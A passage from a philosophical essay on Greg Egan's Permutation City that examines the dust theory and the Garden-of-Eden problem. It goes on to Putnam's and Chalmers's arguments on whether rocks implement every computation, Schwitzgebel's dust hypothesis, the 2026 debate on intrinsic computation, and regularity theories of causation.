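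In experiment three, Durham first divides the Copy and its surroundings into 500 sections, most of them parts of the brain. When the Copy lifts a hand to its eyes, the signals cross tens of thousands of kilometres of cable, and each section waits for the others. The parts still act on one another, so this only applies the claim that a mind can run on any hardware on a larger scale. In the last two trials, distant machines simultaneously compute different moments of the Copy's time, and in the final trial a random procedure assigns the work to the machines.

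Apart from some nausea and giddiness, which it puts down to squeamishness, the Copy notices nothing in any of the trials.

### From shuffled states to dust

The Copy draws a large conclusion from this, in roughly four steps:

1. Normally each state of a mind causes the next. In a shuffled run the computer might produce five moments in the order DBCEA, yet the Copy still experiences ABCDE.
2. The flow of causes in the computer therefore has nothing to do with the flow of experience. Only the pattern matters.
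3. If only the pattern matters, the states could just as well arise by chance. A faulty computer that twitched at random for a thousand years would almost certainly never run through a coherent mind in the order of its twitches, but it might contain one if its states can count in any order.
4. The same goes for the whole universe. Without position, time and causes, all that remains of it is a cloud of random numbers, and the world we know is one way of ordering them.

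This is the dust theory, in which our world is one solution to what the Copy calls "a giant cosmic anagram". The Copy infers that the same dust also makes up billions of other worlds, and that neighbouring moments in those worlds might lie in different galaxies in ours. It compares its discovery to relativity. Einstein's theory lets observers disagree about distances and times, but it allows only smooth stretching, because cutting up spacetime and shuffling the pieces would destroy the order of cause and effect. The Copy wants to drop that order from physics too.

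The novel raises an objection to step 3. By similar reasoning, a warehouse full of paint and canvas already contains the complete works of Rembrandt, if one may redefine which bits of paint are next to which. The Copy agrees that this is absurd but thinks minds are different, because a painting needs somebody outside to see it, while a world with an observer in it has somebody inside "to join up the dots". This reply assumes that a random scattering of states contains an observer, which is what it needs to prove, so it can't use the observer to explain what turns the scattering into a world.

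Step 2 is also weaker than it looks. The computer shuffled the order in which it produced the states, but it still calculated every one of them from the same starting state by the same rules. The Copy admits its states were "contrived". They had a common source, unlike dust or the strangers' lamps in Sydney, Lima and Oslo. So even if shuffling leaves experience intact, it doesn't follow that states arising by chance would produce experience.

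### What the experiments prove

In his notes on the novel, Egan says that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's initial state completely determines its state after each count, however the computer carries out the calculation. Even if shuffling extinguished the Copy's experience for those ten seconds, it would still have memories of an uneventful count and report that nothing had happened, so its report would be the same whether the dust theory was true or false.

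The characters partly realise this. After experiment one, Durham writes (1 + 2) + 3 = 1 + (2 + 3) on the screen, and the Copy complains that solving the same equations in two ways is bound to give the same answer. Egan concedes that it is arguably irrational for them to continue, but he finds it believable that someone obsessed with these ideas would want to try the experiments in case the results surprised them.

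Running a mind backwards also poses a technical problem, because the computer has to know the last state before it can start there. Egan accepts that it could almost certainly not get from a brain at time 0 to the same brain ten seconds later without computing thousands of states in between. The computer scientist Susan Stepney makes the same complaint in *Dust*, a page of criticism of the novel. She attributes the difficulty to computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to go through the steps.

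A reader suggested to Egan that Hashlife might be an exception. Hashlife is an algorithm that can sometimes skip enormous numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Cells in the Game of Life can be arranged to imitate any computation, so one might hope to imitate a brain there and skip ahead. Egan doubts this would work, because Hashlife doesn't speed up every arrangement equally, and those that perform complex computations are unlikely to benefit.

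His own solution is to have the computer work through the intermediate states, up to the ten-second state, in a "non-canonical" encoding. Unlike the ordinary, "canonical" way of storing the Copy, this encoding might scramble the numbers or hide how the data correspond to the layout of the body. For example, if the three-state machine's canonical codes for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, the computer could run it as 58, 13 and 40, with the rule altered to match, and translate only the final 40 back into a 2. It could then write out the canonical states in reverse order, as 2, 1, 0.

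The repair makes the experiment possible but no more informative. If the disguise makes no difference to the Copy, then the Copy already lived through its ten seconds, in the normal order, during the disguised run. The backwards run only repeats them, so it can't show that order is irrelevant. If the disguise does make a difference, experience depends on how the computer represents a state. That is a problem for the dust theory, because states that turn up by chance will rarely be in the canonical code. Egan remarks that many people will find it obvious that the encoding doesn't matter, but that if it is so obvious, the experiments are unnecessary.

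### Stepney's objection to the theory itself

Stepney treats the impossible calculation as a minor quibble, since a theory can be true even if its discoverer found it in an impossible way. Her main objection concerns the ordering of the dust. She argues that with enough freedom to redefine coordinates, a single 0 and a single 1 would be enough dust for every possible Copy, because one could visit the two digits in whatever sequence spells out the Copy's states. But the list of visits would then contain all the information that used to be in the states. She asks where that list is supposed to come from, and says that finding it would take a computation as sophisticated as the one the theory is meant to avoid.

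A simple calculation supports her argument. Suppose that each state of a very simple mind is a three-digit binary number, and that the dust contains all eight such numbers once each. Picking out one of the eight takes three binary digits, exactly as many as writing the number down. Picking out a life of 10,000 states therefore takes 30,000 digits, as many as a complete record of that life. Stepney quotes a joke by Joe Slater in which Egan leaves the last book of a trilogy unwritten and sends his readers a dictionary, since it contains all the words and they need only read them in the right order.

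A defender of the theory can reply that nobody has to find the list. If every ordering of the dust is equally real, the right one exists whether or not anyone picks it out. I think this answers the complaint about searching, but it has a drawback.

If the orderings supply all the content, the dust contributes nothing, much as the clock contributed nothing in Moravec's example. The theory then changes from the scattering claim to the structure claim, that the pattern is enough and no dust needs to exist.

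### Twenty-three ambiguous results

The novel soon casts doubt on whether the experiments took place. Just as Durham is about to pause the Copy, it seems to wake up on a couch in a human body. Durham's partner Elizabeth tells him that he was never a Copy. She says he entered the simulated room as a visitor, with his recent memories suppressed, and that the experiments were a sham, because nobody could perform them on a physical brain.

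Durham decides that both stories are true. The visitor and the Copy had the same experiences until the Copy stopped, so he thinks there was only one stream of experience, which now has two pasts. To test this, he plans to make another Copy, run it for a few days and shut it down abruptly, so that the Copy at least will find out whether its experience continues.

By 2051 Durham believes he has been through this cycle twenty-three times, though he isn't sure of the count. Each time, he remembers being a Copy and then waking as a flesh-and-blood man in a world where the memory has an ordinary explanation. In the latest world, the explanation is mental illness, for which he has had successful surgery. He tells this to Maria Deluca, a programmer he has hired. She answers that the illness explains everything and that nobody could ever test the dust theory. Durham grants the first point but asks,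 "Can't be tested by whom?" He thinks a Copy could test it from the inside, given a better world to wake up in.

### The launch of Elysium

Durham blames his ambiguous results on the virtual worlds his Copies lived in. These worlds are simulated with shortcuts, so when one Copy kicks a door in its apartment building, the paint doesn't mark. Durham thinks such a world is too inconsistent to continue by itself when the computer stops. He thinks a Copy's experience continues instead in the brain of a deluded man, because that explains the experience better.

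Durham therefore wants a world with a single set of laws, and chooses a cellular automaton. This is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. His automaton, called TVC after Alan Turing, John von Neumann and the fictional Chiang, has six dimensions. It can hold a three-dimensional array of computers, each with a three-dimensional memory, and the array builds more computers at its edges forever. The Copies will still be patchwork programs, but they will run on computers made of the automaton's cells, and Durham's Copy will be able to observe those cells directly.

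Sixteen rich Copies pay about two million each for places in this universe, called Elysium. The starting state includes their scans, libraries, a city and a compressed description of a planet. Maria has designed the planet for the Autoverse, a second cellular automaton with its own simplified chemistry, and has seeded it with bacteria that might evolve.

Durham only has to run the first moments of the simulation on real hardware. According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary*, the money lasts for ten hours, during which his Copy runs fifty quick tests on the automaton from the inside. Yee (1995), in a review also titled *Permutation City*, gives the slowdown as 250 to 1, so ten hours (36,000 seconds) of computing gives the inhabitants 144 seconds. After the program stops, the dust is supposed to continue the simulation.

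Yee didn't see why Durham needs such an elaborate set-up, which is a fair question. If every ordering of the dust is real, Elysium exists whether or not anybody launches it, and the clients have paid for something that already existed. But Durham also wants proof that he isn't mad, which requires a particular kind of starting state.

### The Garden-of-Eden problem

A Garden-of-Eden configuration is a state that no earlier state of the automaton can produce. It can occur only as the starting state, set by something other than the automaton's rule. Durham reasons that if he wakes up in Elysium and traces its history back to such a state, no alternative past inside the automaton can explain his memories, so he must have built Elysium from another world.

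In a 2009 addendum to his notes, Egan credits the mathematician Yair Glasner with finding the flaw. Consider a world with only four states, which follow one another like this:

| Present state | Next state |
|---|---|
| W | X |
| X | Y |
| Y | Z |
| Z | X |

No state leads to W, so W is a Garden-of-Eden state. W and Z both lead to X, so an inhabitant who finds the world in state X can't tell whether it has just begun at W or has been going round the loop X, Y, Z forever.

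If none of the four states leads to W, their successors must all be among X, Y and Z, so at least two states must share a successor. This counting argument fails when there are infinitely many states. For example, adding one to 0, 1, 2 and so on never produces 0, yet no two numbers share a successor. Edward Moore and John Myhill showed that a similar result nevertheless holds for cellular automata on infinite grids. Such an automaton has a Garden-of-Eden configuration if and only if two of its states that differ in finitely many cells have the same successor.

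An endless row of lamps illustrates both halves of the theorem. At each tick, a lamp is on if it and its right-hand neighbour were both on at the previous tick, and off otherwise. No row can produce the sequence on, off, on in lamps 1 to 3. Lamp 1 is on only if lamps 1 and 2 were on, and lamp 3 is on only if lamps 3 and 4 were on. But then lamps 2 and 3 were both on, so lamp 2 would be on too. Any row containing this sequence is therefore a Garden of Eden. A completely dark row and a row with one lit lamp share a successor, since both are completely dark at the next tick, and nobody can tell from that result which row came before.

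So the property Durham relies on guarantees that some states of his automaton have more than one possible predecessor. The theorem doesn't imply that every state does, and the states of his own universe might each have only one. But a single erasable pattern, like the lone lit lamp, anywhere in the grid at any tick would give the next state a second possible predecessor. To keep a single history, he would have to rule out all such patterns throughout an ever-growing universe.

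Durham's proof would have a gap even without the theorem. A unique history leading back to W would show that no earlier state of that world produced W, but not that Durham did. A world might simply begin at W with false memories of a builder, and according to the dust theory, one does.

### How the Autoverse undoes the city

Seven thousand years later in Elysium's time, Maria's planet has produced the Lambertians, intelligent swarms of insect-like creatures. Durham finds that he can no longer pause the Autoverse, or slow it below a certain rate relative to the computers that run it. The Lambertians are working out a theory of their world that doesn't require a creator. Durham, Maria and a few others enter the Autoverse to persuade them that the people of Elysium made it, but the Lambertians prefer their own theory. The TVC universe then starts to collapse, and its inhabitants escape by launching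 a new Garden of Eden.

Durham expected Elysium to survive because a self-contained universe was the best explanation of what his Copy had seen. The same standard now works against him, because the Lambertians' explanation of the Autoverse is simpler than the true one, and it prevails. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, connects this with what Egan has called "subjective cosmology", the idea that the universe we experience depends heavily on the structure of our own bodies and minds. On Farnell's reading, the cosmology is still subjective at the end of the novel, but humans and their Copies are no longer its central subjects.

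The dust theory doesn't predict any such contest. If every arrangement that contains observers is real, Elysium survives in one arrangement and the Lambertians exist without it in another, and neither can harm the other. Egan agrees that the ending goes against the "pure" theory. He wrote it to dramatise his dissatisfaction that our universe is more coherent than the theory requires, an objection he has never managed to make precise. He also notes that one could defend the ending as one more possible set of experiences. Yee also says that the novel could have ended in any way at all without inconsistency. But then waking up in Elysium could not have given Durham his proof, because the theory also allows every other awakening.

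## Does every rock already run every mind?

According to the dust theory, states scattered across the universe can make up a mind. A related argument needs only one object, such as a rock. Suppose that a physical system implements a computation whenever someone could pair its successive states with the states of the computation. A rock is always changing slightly as it warms, cools and vibrates, so someone could pair its states with those of any computation. If computational functionalism is also true, every rock runs every possible mind.

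Philosophers call this a triviality argument because it would make "this system computes" true of everything and therefore uninformative. Its conclusion, that every physical system implements every computation at once, is called unlimited pancomputationalism. *Computation in Context* (2024) warns that the argument, if sound, would seriously threaten computational approaches to the mind. It would also support Egan's Durham, because if rocks run minds, a Copy could continue in many places.

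### Four states of a rock

Suppose that someone records the complete physical state of a rock, down to the last atom, at four successive minutes. The sun is warming the rock, so the four states r1, r2, r3 and r4 all differ. The three-state machine, if it starts in A and nobody presses its button, goes through A, B, C and A. The pairing is then easy:

| Time | State of the rock | State of the machine |
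|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r1 | A |
| 12:01 | r2 | B |
| 12:02 | r3 | C |
| 12:03 | r4 | A |

We can count the rock as being in A when it is in r1 or r4, in B when it is in r2, and in C when it is in r3. During these minutes, the rock goes from A to B to C and back to A, as the machine's table requires. The choice of machine did not depend on the rock. A run of a chess program or a simulated brain would have fitted just as well, provided the rock had at least as many different states as the run had steps.

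### Putnam's theorem

Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, and his proof uses this kind of pairing. An open system is one that its surroundings can influence, and a finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states, like the three-state machine. The proof makes the physical assumption that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from some natural clock constantly reaches it and changes it slightly. It also assumes a principle of continuity, roughly that physical fields vary smoothly.

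Putnam's example covers the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The total states the rock passes through in the first minute make up a region s1, those in the second make up s2, and so on up to s7. No total state recurs, so the regions don't overlap. Putnam defines A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", so the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA.

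A succession of states isn't enough for a computation, so Putnam also argues that each state causes the next. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in state A at a certain time, and what the conditions at the rock's boundary are. By continuity, this being could work out the rock's exact total state and, given the later boundary conditions, everything the rock would do afterwards.

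The theorem concerns automata without inputs. Putnam admits that a rock doesn't have the inputs and outputs of a more complicated machine, and for those machines he makes the weaker claim that anything with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that output zero whatever number they receive, one of which first tests whether the number is prime. If Putnam is right, the other machine also implements the prime test. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways.

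### Searle's wall and Moravec's decodings

John Searle made a similar claim but supported it in less detail. He argued that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word-processing program, as Shagrir recounts in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. Searle concluded that computation isn't part of the physics of anything, and that a system computes only relative to an observer who interprets it as computing.

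Moravec argues for accepting every mathematically possible decoding of a simulation. A weather simulation, for example, is a long series of numbers, which a second program decodes into pictures of clouds. He doesn't exclude decodings that are slow or need a lot of computation, because faster computers or better mathematics may make them practical. He also notes that people have often dismissed foreign languages as gibberish because they couldn't understand them. A decoding can even be a huge lookup table that gives a view of a simulated world for each state of a process. For any process, even the idle passage of time, some table produces any chosen series of views. With the right table, the jostling of atoms in a rock can be decoded as the operation of a self-aware mind.

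All the content comes from the table, as it came from the book for Moravec's clock. Moravec compares the set of all interpretations to a library of all possible books in alphabetical order. Finding a book there means choosing its first letter, then its second, and so on, which is as much work as writing it. Stepney made nearly the same complaint about the dust. But Moravec thinks the library is worthless only to outsiders, and that the characters in its more coherent books can still appreciate their own existence.

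Moravec is right that practicality makes a poor cutoff, since whether a rock has a mind can't depend on the price of computers. But one could instead require a decoding to match what the rock would have done in other circumstances, which a table of its actual behavior leaves out. Moravec replies that a book with a script for every possible series of inputs would be as interactive as a running program, much like old textbooks that sent readers to different pages depending on how they answered a question. He is right about the book, but it would be interactive only because the book and its reader respond to the inputs, which the rock still doesn't do.

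### What would the rock have done?

Chalmers develops this limit into a theory of implementation. He accepts states such as "r1 or r4", because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, but he objects to the transitions between them. "If the rock is in A, it goes to B" might mean only that B followed A on the occasions in question. Chalmers requires what he calls a strong conditional, which means that the system would go to B however it came to be in A.

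The rock fails this test even for the transitions it went through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, r1 might have led to a state that isn't in the table. Putnam's omniscient being doesn't help, because it can predict the rock's next state only if it already knows the conditions at the rock's boundary during the next interval as well as the present one, which makes the prediction trivial.

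Putnam's pairing also fails for transitions that the rock never went through. The machine's table specifies what would happen if someone pressed the button at B, but nobody pressed it, so the pairing does not cover that case. In the terms introduced earlier, Putnam has matched the rock to a trace rather than to a machine.

Putnam had already replied to one objection of this kind by arguing that claims about what would have happened depend on which imaginary situations are most similar to the actual one, and that similarity is too vague to use here. Chalmers answers that his conditionals have to hold in all or nearly all situations, as laws of nature do, so they don't depend on similarity. For example, if two bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, that wouldn't be a law of gravity.

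### The clock and the dial

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument by supposing that an object contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably steps through a series of different states whatever happens around it. The dial is a part that can be in any of many states and stays in whichever one it is put. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain both, and he suggests that marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

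Take the three-state machine with its button removed, and add two states, D and E, that lead only to each other. A run that starts in A never reaches D or E. The object can still implement the whole machine:

| Clock reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Dial at 2 | D | E | D | E | D | E |

If the dial stays at 1, the object goes through the states in the top row. The bottom row is also true of it, because if the dial had been at 2, D would have led reliably to E and E to D. Every strong conditional holds as long as the clock doesn't run out of states. The same construction works for any finite automaton without inputs, so Putnam's result holds almost unchanged for those automata.

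Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs do not describe minds well. Each state has only one successor, so the whole structure is just a few lines of states that end in loops. A wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through such a sequence, but neither would be a cognitive system. People whose senses have stopped working have minds but seem to receive no input. Chalmers replies that their brains still have inputs further in, since they would respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex.

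### A thousand histories

Suppose now that the three-state machine has its button back, and that snapping one's fingers near the rock counts as pressing it. At 12:00 the rock is in r1, which stands for A. The machine must go to B if nobody presses the button and stay in A if somebody does. But the rock goes to r2 whether or not anyone snaps, so the pairing fails at the first tick because r2 would have to stand for both B and A.

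An object that does respond to the button has to respond correctly in every possible history. If the button is either pressed or untouched at each of ten ticks, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. An actual run is only one of them, and a pairing based on that run doesn't cover the other 1,023.

This sounds like a very demanding condition, but Chalmers finds a cheap way to meet it. The object only has to keep a list of its inputs. Imagine a strip of paper on which a simple device writes 1 whenever someone presses the button and 0 at every other tick. After three ticks the strip is in one of eight states:

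| Strip | Machine's run | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | A, B, C, A | A |
| 001 | A, B, C, A | A |
| 010 | A, B, A, B | B |
| 011 | A, B, A, A | A |
| 100 | A, A, B, C | C |
| 101 | A, A, B, A | A |
| 110 | A, A, A, B | B |
| 111 | A, A, A, A | A |

We can count a strip that reads 010 or 110 as being in B, one that reads 100 as being in C, and the rest as being in A. Longer strips work the same way, and ten squares are enough to give each of the 1,024 histories its own physical state. No state then has to stand for two things at once, so all the strong conditionals hold. The device therefore implements the three-state machine by Chalmers's definition, even though it only keeps a record.

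Any object with an input list and a dial implements every finite automaton that shares its input-output behaviour. The lazy machine that always outputs zero would implement the prime test if someone attached a recorder and a dial to it. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive. It also revives a peculiar form of behaviourism. If minds were automata of this kind, any two people with the same behavioural dispositions would have the same mind, provided each carried a video camera and a dial.

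### Separate parts

This works for the note-taking device because the machine's states have no internal structure, so any collection of strips can stand for state A. A brain's state, by contrast, consists of the states of billions of neurons, each of which depends on particular others. Chalmers therefore describes minds with what he calls combinatorial state automata, whose states have many components. A rule for each component determines its next value from the present values of the components and inputs. To implement one of these automata, a physical system must have a distinct region for every component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

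Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe a machine of this kind that is small enough to check by hand. It has two components, x and y, and an input u, each of which is 0 or 1. At each tick, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and u is 1, and 0 otherwise.

One could try to fake this machine with two strips of paper, one for x and one for y, each listing the inputs so far. Both components start at 0. A first input of 0 leaves both at 0, while a first input of 1 leaves x = 0 and y = 1. If we combine the x-strip from the first history, which reads 0, with the y-strip from the second, which reads 1, together they stand for x = 0 and y = 1, so x must become 1 at the next tick. But if the next input is 0, the x-strip will read 00, which already stands for x = 0 because two inputs of 0 leave both components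 at 0. The fake machine gives the wrong answer because what happens to the x-strip doesn't depend on the y-strip.

The fake works only if every strip copies the contents of all the others at every tick. With three components, each strip roughly triples in length at each tick, so after 100 ticks it is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. With a hundred billion components, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain, eight ticks would multiply the length by 10⁸⁸. No rock has room for strips that long, and Chalmers suspects that the laws of physics forbid any system that grows in this way.

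### What survives

The theory doesn't exclude these fake implementations in principle. Chalmers thinks they lack the right causal structure and suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. How much this matters depends on how computation is connected with experience. If the right computation produces experience only because of a law of nature, a system that couldn't exist in nature is no objection to the theory, but if the connection holds by logic alone, the mere possibility of such a system is a problem.

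His account may also be too strict. Computers with virtual memory clearly run programs, but they move a value from place to place as space becomes free, so no fixed region corresponds to it.

A milder kind of multiplicity certainly remains, because everything implements the automaton with one state and most things implement many automata at once. Shagrir argues that cases in which one system simultaneously implements automata that ought to have different minds undermine the claim that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. Chalmers expects two minds in such a case, just as one computer can run two programs, and proposes assigning a mind to the pair of system and automaton instead of the system alone. His proposal is consistent, but it means that the number of minds may differ from the number of brains.

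Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's theorem and defends a weaker claim, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. The rock in the first table does this, which is consistent with Chalmers's theory. The theory shows that rocks don't implement minds, but whether they have experiences anyway depends on whether transitions that a system never uses can affect its experience. The theory can't settle that by itself.

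### Do dust clouds compute?

In *Reality+* (2022), a book about virtual worlds, Chalmers applied his theory to Egan's novel. His *Précis of Reality+* summarises the book's twenty-first chapter as an argument that physical computation requires causal and counterfactual structure. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), he explains that the dust has no spatial or temporal properties and no patterns of cause and effect, so nothing is true about what it would have done if something else had happened. A computer's circuits do have such patterns. Chalmers can therefore hold that a simulated world is real, the main claim of his book, and deny that a cloud of dust contains one.

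He also exchanged emails with Egan, who defended a different theory of causation. If causality is only correlation, as Egan assumes in his notes, the dust might seem to have all the causality that a mind could need. It might even contain the unused transitions, since somewhere in the dust there is a state B with the button pressed, and somewhere else a state A to follow it.

A serious weakness of this defence is that the dust also contains a state C, and nothing in the dust makes A a better successor to the pressed B than C is. Under a strong conditional, a pressed B would lead to A in all or nearly all cases, but in unordered dust every state follows every other equally well. The correlations appear only after someone picks an ordering that produces them. So even if causation is only correlation, a defender of the dust must still explain why correlations within a hand-picked ordering should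 count.

Chalmers has the same worry about Tegmark. He thinks a physical theory will be true of almost anything, including dust, if its only claim is that some entities have a certain mathematical structure. In slides for his lecture *Structuralism and the Limits of Skepticism*, he connects this with Newman's objection to Russell. Purely mathematical conditions on implementing a computation would be nearly empty for the same reason Russell's structures were, and adding a causal condition gives them content.

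*Information, computation, and reality* (2022), a blog post about the book, questions whether this excludes a purely mathematical world, because causality is arguably itself a relation. The doubt seems reasonable, since the three-state machine, as an abstract structure, already includes its whole transition table, even entries that a particular run doesn't use, such as the one for a press at B. The rock and the dust both lack this complete table. If the abstract machine still fails to compute, it must be because even a complete table doesn't make anything happen. Chalmers's case is therefore stronger against the dust than against Tegmark.

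### Which premise should go?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2009), in *The Dust Hypothesis*, derives the hypothesis without relying on loose pairings. He starts with a version of the any-hardware claim. He adds that a mind's states can have gaps between them and lie in different places, that their order in outside time doesn't matter, and that a brain in a vat could have the same experiences as a brain in a body. These premises seem to imply that if equivalents of all your mental states exist somewhere, in any order and however far apart, a duplicate of you exists. A vast enough universe will contain such equivalents, so you have a duplicate spread across space and time, and so do many possible variants of you.

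Schwitzgebel takes the conclusion to be absurd and looks for the step to reject. He considers three candidates:

- **The material doesn't matter.** One could follow Searle and deny this. Most philosophers of mind would then disagree, and so would most science fiction.
- **Scattered equivalents are enough for a duplicate.** One could insist that each state must actually cause the next.
- **The universe contains all the equivalents.** One could argue that the states of a sophisticated mind are so complex that they occur only inside coherent, brain-like packages.

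He is uneasy about requiring causes. A freak accident might create a person from nothing, and lightning might destroy that person a moment later, but the person would still have been conscious in between. Someone might have an idea because of a stroke. Or chance might produce a duplicate of you at the instant you were destroyed, and he thinks your stream of experience could well continue in the duplicate. These cases incline him to think that actual causal connections aren't necessary, which leaves the other two steps.

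The third candidate depends on cosmology. One reader objects that a finite universe is unlikely to produce anything as complicated as a brain state by chance, and Schwitzgebel agrees that this is a problem. Another objects that dust has no dispositions, since it isn't set to do anything in particular. Schwitzgebel answers that a rich enough universe would by chance produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of your brain, which would have the same dispositions as yours while it lasted. It is more plausible that thicker slices of a mind have experiences, but they are also less likely to arise by chance.

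Chalmers's arguments against the rock don't apply to slices of this kind, because each slice would have responded differently to a different input, like the thousand lamps with live reset switches described earlier. His theory still denies that the slices together implement your mind, because they lack the causal link it requires, as do the strangers' lamps, but Schwitzgebel's cases challenge that requirement.

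### Is computation only a description?

A dispute in 2026 revived Searle's claim that computation exists only relative to an observer. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that treating computation as an intrinsic physical process is a mistake. Physics is continuous, and somebody has to sort it into a finite set of meaningful states before there are any symbols to compute with. Lerchner calls this sorting "alphabetizing" and calls whoever does it the mapmaker. The mapmaker must already have experiences, so computation can't be what produces experience in the first place. Kanai and Ma agree that an arbitrary mapping proves nothing, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion:

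| | Lerchner | Kanai and Ma |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a process a computation of the relevant kind? | An experiencing agent's description of it | The system's own causal organisation |
| Why doesn't a rock run a mind? | Running a program never amounts to having a mind | The rock would not respond to changes as the mind would |
| Could a simulated brain be conscious? | Only because of its physical constitution, never because of its program | Yes, if consciousness depends on causal organisation and the computer has the right one |

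PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* reports an example Lerchner calls the melody paradox. A series of stable voltages in a device could represent a melody, the same melody backwards, stock prices or noise, depending on the key someone uses to interpret them. Nothing about the voltages favours one key over another.

This is a good argument that voltages don't mean anything by themselves. But the melody and the stock prices differ only in what people call the states, like the even and odd numbers in Tegmark's two-element structure. A functionalist can say that experience depends on what all the keys have in common, namely which states there are and how each would lead to the next. According to the same report, Lerchner accepts that physics alone can divide a continuous process into separate states, but says that only a mapmaker can turn those states into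 an alphabet. If so, the pattern of transitions exists before anyone uses a key to interpret it.

He would therefore have to show either that this pattern also depends on an observer or that it isn't enough for experience. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that it does depend on an observer. Some accounts treat computation as a real property of physical mechanisms, but they reply that the physical facts alone don't determine which states to distinguish or where the system ends, so someone still has to choose. They think consciousness depends on self-organising physical processes with a metabolism, and that an artificial system might conceivably have such processes.

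But a description can involve choices and still be true independently of them. People choose where a mountain ends and the valley begins, and some choices are better than others, but the slope of the ground doesn't depend on the choice. The philosopher Frances Egan replies similarly, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, to the charge of confusing a map with its territory. She argues that a model attributes properties to a system and is true if the system has them. To meet this reply, Lerchner and his successors would need a case in which two equally good choices gave incompatible answers about the causal organisation itself, not just about what to call its states.

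Kanai and Ma try to specify an organisation that doesn't depend on an observer's choices. They distinguish implementation, for which it is enough that some suitable mapping exists, from intrinsic realisation, for which the states in the mapping must also be the system's own. A grouping of physical states is intrinsic if it meets five conditions:

1. Physical processes inside the system carry it from one group to another.
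2. Interventions on the system change the groups in a lawful way.
3. Renaming the variables makes no difference to the structure.
4. Each group owes its identity to its causal role and not to a meaning that somebody gives it.
5. The present group, together with the input and any intervention, determines the next group.

Kanai and Ma test the idea on the machine with components x and y, which outputs the value of x. One candidate has two lasting registers, one for each component. Another is a circuit without loops, which has a fresh pair of parts for each tick and so needs twenty-two parts for ten ticks, counting the starting pair. The two produce identical outputs for every series of inputs, but holding y at 1 throughout means fixing one register in the first and eleven parts in the second. A third candidate stores the right output for every history, which takes 2,047 entries for histories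 of up to ten inputs, and no part of it corresponds to y. By Kanai and Ma's standard, only the machine with registers realises the original. Chalmers's theory also requires a separate region for each component, but Kanai and Ma go further by asking which interventions and measurements the system's own organisation makes available.

The five conditions may not pick out a single organisation for each system. Suppose a clock counts ticks forever, and we sort the ticks by their remainder when divided by three. Each group reliably leads to the next, and pushing the clock forward by a tick changes the group in a lawful way. The clock therefore seems to realise the cycle A, B, C by its own organisation. But dividing by four or five would work just as well, and would give a longer cycle. No mind is a simple cycle, so this does not make the clock a mind, but a brain or a computer could also have several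 intrinsic groupings, some finer than others.

Kanai and Ma acknowledge this difficulty, which they call the grain-selection problem, and leave it unsolved. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of physical cause-effect structure, solves it by allowing consciousness only at the grain where a measure of integration is highest. Kanai and Ma have no such rule and leave open the possibility that one system has experiences at several grains at once. They can therefore say when two systems share an organisation at a given grain, but not how many experiencers either system contains.

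They would also have to show that consciousness depends on causal organisation. Their central theorem is that a machine with the same intrinsic organisation as a conscious brain has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions and the assumption that consciousness depends on that organisation. The theorem gives someone who rejects that assumption no reason to think that a simulated brain is conscious.

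## Must the parts of a mind act on one another?

One objection to the dust theory is that scattered states, like the strangers' lamps, don't cause one another. Egan replies that the whole point of the theory is that "there is nothing more to causality than the correlations between states".

### The barometer and the storm

Egan's reply resembles the regularity theory of causation, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In a simple version of the theory, one event causes another if the first happens just before the second and close to it, and events of the second kind always follow events of the first kind.

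The usual counterexample is a barometer, whose needle drops before a storm but doesn't cause it, because falling air pressure causes both. Many philosophers therefore prefer a counterfactual theory, on which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Holding the needle still would not prevent the storm, so the needle is not a cause.

Someone who thinks that causation is only correlation can answer by looking at more barometers. Some barometers jam or leak and the storm comes anyway, whereas storms follow changes in air pressure much more dependably. Over enough cases, correlations alone could identify air pressure as the cause. The barometer example therefore shows that Egan's premise is plausible only if one counts every case, including exceptions to the pattern, but it doesn't refute the premise.

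The dust theory can't count every correlation as causation, because the correlations in the dust appear only after someone picks an ordering. Suppose someone tosses two coins a thousand times, keeps the roughly five hundred tosses on which they match, and throws away the rest. The coins agree every time in the remaining list, but only because of the selection. A mind in the dust is a selection of this kind, so even a regularity theory of causation gives no reason to say that one of the mind's states causes the next. The simple regularity theory also needs facts about which events are close together and which come first, and unordered dust has no such facts.

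A defender can reply that if the dust theory is true, our own world is just one ordering of the dust. The causes in our brains are then regularities within that ordering, and a scattered mind has the same sort of regularities within its own ordering. This reply is consistent, but it assumes the theory. Egan needs his premise to persuade people who think that brains contain real causes and dust doesn't, and it can't do that if they must first accept that brains are dust.

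### A brain in pieces

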